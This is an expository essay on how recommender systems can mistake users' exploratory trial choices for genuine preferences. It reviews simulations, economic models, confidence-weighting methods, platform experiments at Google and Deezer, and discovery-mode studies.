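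But suppose that half of all diners look only at the first restaurant on the list and order from it. About 51% will then order noodles again, and the app will record another success. Curiosity led to the first order, but most of the repeat orders happen because the app lists the noodle restaurant first.

Evidence supports several steps of this loop. Deliveroo and DoorDash have both used past orders to decide what to show customers, and neither company describes treating trials differently from other orders. Uber Eats shows people more restaurants like those they often order from. Recommendations made MovieLens users more likely to watch a film.

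The first step of the loop, in which orders placed out of curiosity distort a platform's estimate of someone's taste, is an inference from the theory. So is the claim that the whole loop operates on real platforms.

Simulations show how a system can go wrong when it learns from the results of its own recommendations. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving in every round. Users chose an item based on what they knew about it and its position on the list. The second item had to seem about 1.7 times as good as the first for a user to choose it.

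When the researchers trained the algorithms only once, users' choices became slightly too similar and then recovered. Retraining the algorithms every round made users' choices more alike than ideal recommendations would have, without benefiting users correspondingly more. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

However, these simulated users never chose an item to learn about it. On average, they knew 98% of an item's value before choosing it. The simulation therefore demonstrates the feedback loop but not the mistake of counting a trial as a preference.

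Other simulations have produced conflicting results about how such loops affect variety. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses Amazon purchase data and finds that individuals' purchases become more varied while demand concentrates on a few popular products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) finds that individuals' consumption becomes less varied when they adopt recommendations at a fixed rate. It also notes that feedback loops are hard to study on real platforms because researchers have limited access to company data and can usually observe users only for short periods.

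Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant can lock someone into a worse option by misreading their learning. In their model, a person repeatedly asks for one of two options but knows the value of only one. The assistant sees the requests but not how much the person enjoys the results, and always provides whichever option the person has requested most often. This works well for someone who knows what they like and makes occasional mistakes. But someone who is still learning might have a bad first experience with the unknown option and ask for the known one instead. If the assistant provides it, neither will ever switch back, even if the unknown option is better, because the person learns nothing new from the known one. The person always asks for whatever has seemed best so far, so the result applies to people who learn from experience even if they don't explore deliberately.

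### Wanting to find out

If ten more dinners lie ahead, trying B leaves the diner about 1.33 points better off on average, so ordering from B is not a mistake. The order reflects a real preference for the combination of a meal at B and learning how good B is.

Economists have formally modeled this kind of choice. In *Learning the Krepsian State* (Piermont, Takeoka and Teper, 2016), a person who chooses what to consume also chooses what information they will receive about their own tastes. In *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017), people choose between pairs, each made up of something to consume now and a menu to choose from afterwards. They learn how much they like something by consuming it, and use this knowledge to choose from the menu. Cooke shows that a person's willingness to experiment partly reveals how uncertain they are about their tastes.

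A diner might choose restaurant B on their first night in town but restaurant A on their last, even though their expectations of both haven't changed. This suggests they chose B to learn about it. An order log rarely contains such a comparison because it doesn't record how many more dinners the customer expects to have.

Revealed preference can therefore still be useful if the platform is clear about what the choice reveals. A platform that only wants to predict first orders can treat V + βσ as the restaurant's value and correctly predict that 62% of diners will choose B. Recommending B may even help them, provided they have at least two dinners left in which to use what they learn. But if the platform keeps recommending B after diners have found out what it's like, the 63 who turned out to prefer A would get about 0.56 points less from each further meal at B than from a meal at A.

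### Doubts about the favourite

A person may also look at an alternative to learn about what they already have. *Exploration Is Not What It Seeks* (He, 2025) calls this catalytic exploration. Someone with doubts about their job might interview for a position they expect to turn down, because the comparison helps them judge their current job.

In the model, the current option has an expected value of μ₀, but the person is unsure how well it suits them, with a standard deviation of σₑ. An alternative has a lower expected value, μ₁. Examining it reveals the true value of both. He divides the benefit into a switching value, which comes from uncertainty about the alternative, and a catalytic value, which comes from uncertainty about the current option. The catalytic value is

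σₑ × φ(Δ/σₑ) − Δ × Φ(−Δ/σₑ), with Δ = μ₀ − μ₁

Suppose instead that the diner expects A to be worth 4.2 points, with an uncertainty of 0.6, and knows that B is worth exactly 4.0. The catalytic value of comparing them is about 0.153 per later meal, the same as the gain from trying B in the earlier example, where the diner was sure about A and unsure about B. If the diner has an uncertainty of 0.6 about both restaurants, the total benefit rises to about 0.248, of which 0.153 is catalytic.

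A value learner that counted every look at B's menu as interest in B would misread such a diner, who might return to A more confident in it. The model concerns people who learn by inspecting an alternative without consuming it, so it applies more directly to clicks and page views than to orders. A diner could also order from another pizzeria to check whether their usual one is really good, but applying the model to that order would extend it beyond its original setting.

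He argues that catalytic exploration can explain why people examine so many options they reject, such as products they leave in online shopping carts. But the catalytic value depends on a realistic chance of switching. In the example where B is worth exactly 4.0, the diner would discover 37% of the time that A is worse, and switch. If B were worth only 2.2, A would almost never turn out to be worse, and the catalytic value would be close to zero. The theory explains why people often reject the alternatives they examine, but not why they would examine ones they are almost certain to reject. It also assumes that looking at an alternative reveals how well the current option suits the person, which may be more true of jobs than of pizzerias.

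One prediction is that people who explore without switching will value what they already have more highly afterwards. A delivery app could check whether customers who browse other menus and then reorder from their favourite restaurant become more loyal to it. It would need to choose at random which customers see the other menus, since those who choose to browse may already be less satisfied with their favourite.

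## How recommender systems can allow for users who are exploring

To avoid mistaking curiosity for liking, a platform can give first orders less weight, watch what customers do afterwards, model how they learn, or ask them. Researchers have tested some of these methods on real users and others only in simulations.

### Giving single plays less weight

Many recommender systems attach a confidence score to each pair of a user and an item. Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, describe a common version:

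c = 1 + α × r

Here r is the number of times the user has interacted with the item, and α sets how quickly confidence grows. The score is often used in matrix factorisation, which predicts each user's interest in each item from patterns across all users. The system is trained to predict 1 for items the user has consumed and 0 for the rest, and it multiplies each squared error by c. With α = 40, the score is 1 for a restaurant the customer has never tried, 41 after one order and 401 after ten.

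A favourite therefore gets more weight than a trial, but the trial still counts in the restaurant's favour. In the earlier example, 63 of 100 first-time customers turned out to like restaurant B less than their usual restaurant, A. Even if none of those 63 ordered from B again, the system would still aim to predict 1 for all of them.

Sguerra and colleagues question the assumption that more plays are always better evidence of liking, since people also tire of songs. They studied about 11 million interactions between 40,600 Deezer users and 12,500 tracks, from histories covering January 2022 to May 2023. They left out tracks played in the first six months, so that a first play in the data was more likely to be the user's actual first play. They counted a play of at least 30 seconds as a listen and a shorter one as a skip.

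For each number of earlier plays, they estimated the probability that a user would listen rather than skip. They described their belief about this probability with a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose mean is a/(a + b). They started from Beta(5, 5), which has a mean of 0.5, then added one to a for each listen and one to b for each skip.

Suppose 100 people who have played a song three times come across it again, and 80 of them listen. The belief becomes Beta(85, 25), with a mean of 85/110 ≈ 0.77 and a 95% range of about 0.69 to 0.85. If 8,000 out of 10,000 had listened, the mean would be 0.80 and the range only about 0.79 to 0.81. A mean near 0.5 indicates that users behave inconsistently, while a wide range indicates too little data.

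The probability of listening peaked at around ten plays and then fell, much like the curve in the earlier Deezer study. The range widened at high play counts, which few users reached. Users behaved differently at the first encounter than at later ones. Sguerra and colleagues suggest that people are interested in hearing a song once, so what they do afterwards better represents their preferences. That fits the idea that first plays are partly exploratory. But this part of the analysis excluded people whose only interaction with a song was one full listen, including those who tried it and never went back.

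The researchers then used these estimates as weights. They combined the play count with the time since the last play, because people were also more likely to listen when they replayed a song immediately or about a day later. The table compares the best of these new weightings with the best standard one, on Deezer data and public Last.fm data. It shows the percentage of held-out songs that the system placed among its top recommendations for the right user.

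| Data | Length of list | Best standard weighting | Best new weighting | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | 10 songs | 2.39% | 2.47% | 3.4% |
| Deezer | 20 songs | 4.75% | 4.84% | 1.7% |
| Last.fm | 10 songs | 3.43% | 3.51% | 2.2% |
| Last.fm | 20 songs | 5.72% | 5.80% | 1.4% |

These gains are statistically significant but small. The Deezer test had about 20,800 users with two held-out songs each, so the improvement in the first row is about 34 more songs out of 41,600. No single version of the new weighting was best on both datasets, so a platform would have to find out which one suits its data.

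The method also gives every first play the same value, 0.5, which is the system's starting estimate, because there is no earlier play to measure the time from. If later plays had a value of 0.8, five plays would count for 0.5 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.7, or 7.4 times as much as one play, compared with five times as much under a simple count. This reduces the influence of people who play a song once, but a jazz fan's first play of a new jazz record counts the same as a curious newcomer's.

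The test measures how well the system predicts first plays, because the held-out songs were ones the user had not played before. If someone tried a song out of curiosity and disliked it, the recommendation would still count as correct. The results therefore show that the weights help predict what people will play next, but don't show whether they help identify what people will keep liking.

Weighting takes little effort, since platforms already have the data. The main drawback is for new items, because most of their early orders are first orders. If a platform gives those orders little weight, it will take longer to identify a good new restaurant.

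### Using what happens after a trial

Later orders can help distinguish a successful trial from a failed one. In the earlier example, a first-time customer had about a 37% chance of finding B better than A. Suppose customers who prefer B choose it for half of their later orders, while those who prefer A choose B for 5% of theirs. If the next order is from B, the chance that the customer prefers B rises to 85%. If it is from somewhere else, the chance falls to 24%, and after five orders in a row from elsewhere it is 2%.

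This information takes time to collect. Deliveroo customers in the 2018 data ordered about once a week, so five more orders would take more than a month. The platform's ranking can also affect whether people return, for instance if it puts earlier choices in an "Order again" row.

Not returning is weak evidence of dislike when people tire of things quickly. If customers who prefer B want a change after eating there and have only a 10% chance of choosing it next time, one order from elsewhere lowers the probability that a customer prefers B from 37% to 36%. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) includes this kind of satiation in a model of how often users return to a platform. In the model, users' interest declines with extended use, so they may visit less even when the recommendations are good.

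When people usually consume something only once, such as a film or a wedding cake, a platform can learn almost nothing about whether they liked it from the lack of a repeat purchase. It would need a rating, or evidence that they went on to choose similar things. Some signs of satisfaction may appear sooner. According to *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023), earlier research found that listeners' behaviour on individual tracks can indicate how satisfied they are with music discovery.

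Time spent on a platform is a poor substitute for these signs. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user with an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. After each item, the impulsive side continues automatically with probability p. Otherwise, the forward-looking side decides whether to stay.

For example, suppose each item takes time worth 1 unit to the user and gives them 2 units of value while they still benefit. If there is an 80% chance after each item that they would benefit from another, a session contains five worthwhile items on average. The impulsive side then adds an average of p/(1 − p) items that give the user nothing. With p = 0.5, the average session has six items and leaves the user 10 − 6 = 4 units better off. With p = 0.8, it has nine items and leaves them only 1 unit better off, but the platform would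 see only that sessions had become longer. With p = 0.9, it would have 14 items and leave them 4 units worse off, so the forward-looking side stops visiting.

Unlike this kind of overuse, exploration can be in a person's interest, but a platform that counts consumption as liking misreads both.

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose inferring what is useful to people from whether they come back to the platform. In their model, each session raises the rate of later visits in two ways. Gratification has a strong effect that fades quickly, while usefulness has a weaker effect at first but lasts longer. With the fading rates from their simulations, a session that ended t units of time ago adds

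g × 4 × exp(−4t) + u × exp(−t)

to the current rate of visits, where g and u are the average numbers of further visits that the session directly triggers through gratification and usefulness. If both are 0.25, gratification initially adds 1.0 to the rate and usefulness adds 0.25. One unit of time later, gratification adds only 0.018 and usefulness adds 0.092. Visits after a longer gap are therefore better evidence that the earlier session was useful.

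Agarwal and colleagues prove that the timing of visits is enough to separate the two effects if the effects fade at different rates, the content is varied enough, and what users see does not depend on when they visited before. A platform that updates its recommendations after each visit would probably break the last condition.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data. Recommending items by their estimated usefulness gave simulated users the most utility the set-up allowed, while recommending by engagement gave them about half as much, even when gratification and usefulness were only slightly opposed. But one of the simulations used about a million sessions from a single user, which a real person visiting ten times a day would need 280 years to produce. They suggest pooling data from similar users, which would reduce the amount needed from each.

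Returning to a platform is also different from returning to an item. A diner who tries B and dislikes it may open the same app a week later to order from A. The model would treat that visit as evidence that the session with B went well. Data from many sessions might show that restaurants like B do little to bring people back, but one bad trial would have little effect on the model's estimates. The model also assumes that people's tastes are fixed and doesn't describe how they find out what they like.

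### Modelling the user as a learner

In principle, a platform could estimate the uncertainty bonus and subtract it, which would correct the ranking of A and B for the diner with β = 0.5. But if the diner avoids uncertainty, the same correction increases the error. With β = −0.5, the diner's choices make B appear 0.45 points worse than A, when it is actually 0.20 points worse. A platform that assumes β is 0.5 and subtracts 0.25 will conclude that B is 0.70 points worse, which doubles the error. Since estimates of β differ in sign across studies, a platform should estimate it for its own customers before making this correction.

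Chan and colleagues proved that an assistant can lock someone into a worse option by misreading how they learn. They also studied how much it helps to model that learning correctly. In their simulations, a person asks for one of four options in each of 50 rounds, and each option gives a payoff of either 1 or 0. The assistant sees the request but not the payoff, and may provide a different option. The table shows how much an assistant changed the person's total payoff under each assumption it made about them.

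| How the simulated person learns | Assistant knows how the person learns | Assistant assumes the person already knows the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper confidence rule with softmax noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |

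A person who repeats a choice after a success and switches after a failure learns poorly alone but is the easiest to help. The assistant can tell from each request whether the last option succeeded, so it can infer rewards it never sees and choose almost as well as the best unassisted learner. A person who uses Thompson sampling is harder to help because the random draws obscure what they have learned.

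The assistant has to know which rule the person follows. When it wrongly assumed Thompson sampling, it reduced the payoff of the first kind of learner in the table by 2.18. But an assistant trained on that first kind improved the payoffs of all four kinds. This is encouraging for platforms, which can't know exactly how each customer learns, though real people may follow none of these rules. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the approach to people who avoid risk, with an assistant that can observe how much each option's payoff varies.

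In another version, the assistant could choose an option itself or let the person choose. It learned to try the options evenly at first so the person could judge them, then watch what the person chose, and finally provide the option that seemed best. A delivery app can't change someone's order, but it could do something similar by showing a new customer a varied list and giving more weight to their later choices.

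### Experiments on exploration by platforms

Large platforms have tested system-side exploration on real users. In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) report experiments at Google on a platform with billions of users. They use "user exploration" to mean that the system shows people things outside their known interests, whether or not those people are looking for anything new.

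The researchers sorted items into 10,000 topics. In one version of the system, they quadrupled the reward for a recommendation if the user responded positively to it and had not engaged with its topic in the previous seven days. For example, if positive responses are otherwise worth the same and recommendations on familiar topics get one 20% of the time, recommendations on unfamiliar topics need one only 5% of the time to earn the same average reward.

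In tests on past data, a similar version of the system scored lower on predicting what people would consume (0.063, down from 0.070) but higher on making recommendations that were both relevant and surprising (0.044, up from 0.037). In a six-week live experiment, the bonus significantly improved the platform's main measure of user enjoyment, and users also returned on more days. Another version, which only spread recommendations more widely, did not significantly improve enjoyment. A live test that rewarded unfamiliar content providers instead of unfamiliar topics also had no clear effect.

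These results suggest that people benefit from seeing relevant topics outside their recent habits, but they don't show that the system detected when users were exploring. It treated a positive response to an unfamiliar topic as the discovery of an interest and gave it extra weight, although if an uncertainty bonus contributed to the response, that would be a reason to give it less. The reward included the user's later activity, so a click followed by nothing received a lower reward than one that began a long visit, but the later activity could involve completely different topics. Satiation could also explain part of the benefit, since a topic counted as unfamiliar if someone had not watched it for eight days, even if they had loved it for years.

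Bi, Chi and colleagues (2023), also at Google, report that ordinary experiments often find a neutral or even negative effect of exploring new items on engagement, because they miss its long-term benefits. This can happen partly because the treatment and control groups share the same catalogue. If the system finds a good video by showing it to the treatment group, it can also recommend that video to the control group, which shrinks the difference between them. Bi and colleagues designed experiments that measure how exploration enlarges the set of items people watch, and linked that growth to users' long-term experience. They also tested an algorithm that directs exploration towards items for which the system's predictions are uncertain, though a user may already know exactly what to expect from a video the system has no data on.

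### Asking users and offering a discovery mode

The most direct way to find out whether someone is exploring is to ask. A delivery app could ask some first-time customers whether they expected to like the restaurant or mainly wanted to find out if they would. A random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share of curious customers to within about five percentage points, if they all answered. The app could then adjust how much weight it gives first orders for each type of restaurant. But people don't always know why they chose something, and too many questions would annoy them.

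Platforms can also tell users which recommendations are exploratory. Kim (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, notes that systems usually mix exploratory items into the list without identifying them, because these items often don't match the user's interests. Labelling them would make a poor match easier to interpret, because the user would know the suggestion was a guess. Labels might also attract curious users, so the platform would still need to record how they felt afterwards.

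Recommender systems can also let people say what they want as they explore. Cai, Jin and Chen (2021), in *Critiquing for Music Exploration in Conversational Recommender Systems*, studied a system in which users respond to a suggested song by asking for one that differs in a particular way. One of the designs they compared made the experience seem more serendipitous. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) develops a method for controlling recommender systems with natural language. A listener could then say that they are trying out jazz this week and don't want it to take over their usual recommendations.

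*Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues, 2025), a study from Delft University of Technology and the music video company XITE, tested a full discovery mode. Each participant chose 20 songs they liked and an unfamiliar genre to explore, then received 120 recommendations in six steps of 20. One group heard songs from the new genre immediately. The other two groups started with songs close to their existing tastes and moved gradually towards the new genre. In one of these two groups, the system also adapted to participants' likes and dislikes.

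To plan the gradual route, the researchers linked each song to its ten most similar songs and found paths from the participant's favourites to the new genre. The adaptive system used a beta distribution to estimate how much the participant would enjoy each path, starting at Beta(1, 1). If they liked a song, the estimate for its path rose from 0.50 to 0.67. If the current song on another path had a similarity of 0.8 to the liked song, that path received 0.8 of a like, and its estimate rose to 0.64. The system therefore used the participant's reaction to one song to predict their reactions to similar ones, much as people generalise between restaurants in the models of restaurant choice.

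| Measure | Immediate | Gradual | Gradual and adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who finished | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Songs liked, out of 120 | 14.3 | 42.3 | 47.7 |
| Share of songs from the new genre that they liked | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Final affinity for the new genre (7-point scale) | 1.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

The gradual groups together did significantly better than the immediate group on all three measures of liking. The share of new-genre songs that listeners liked is a fairer comparison than the total number of likes, because the gradual groups heard many songs close to their existing favourites. Even so, the gradual groups may have heard songs from parts of the new genre that suited them better. The additional benefit of adapting to feedback was not statistically significant.

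Only 21 of the 30 people who began the study finished it, and some participants worked for a music video platform. If people who disliked their recommendations were more likely to drop out, the results would overstate how well the method worked. Each session also took about an hour, far more effort than most listeners would make. Nonnemaker and colleagues cite earlier work in which users found a system more helpful when they could adjust how personalised its recommendations were. Such a control would be a simpler feature to offer.

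In a discovery mode, users tell the platform that they are exploring and rate what they find, which they don't do in an ordinary play. The platform can then treat the first play as a trial and the rating as evidence of liking. However, someone who has set out to like jazz may rate it generously, so the platform should also check whether they still choose jazz after leaving the discovery mode.
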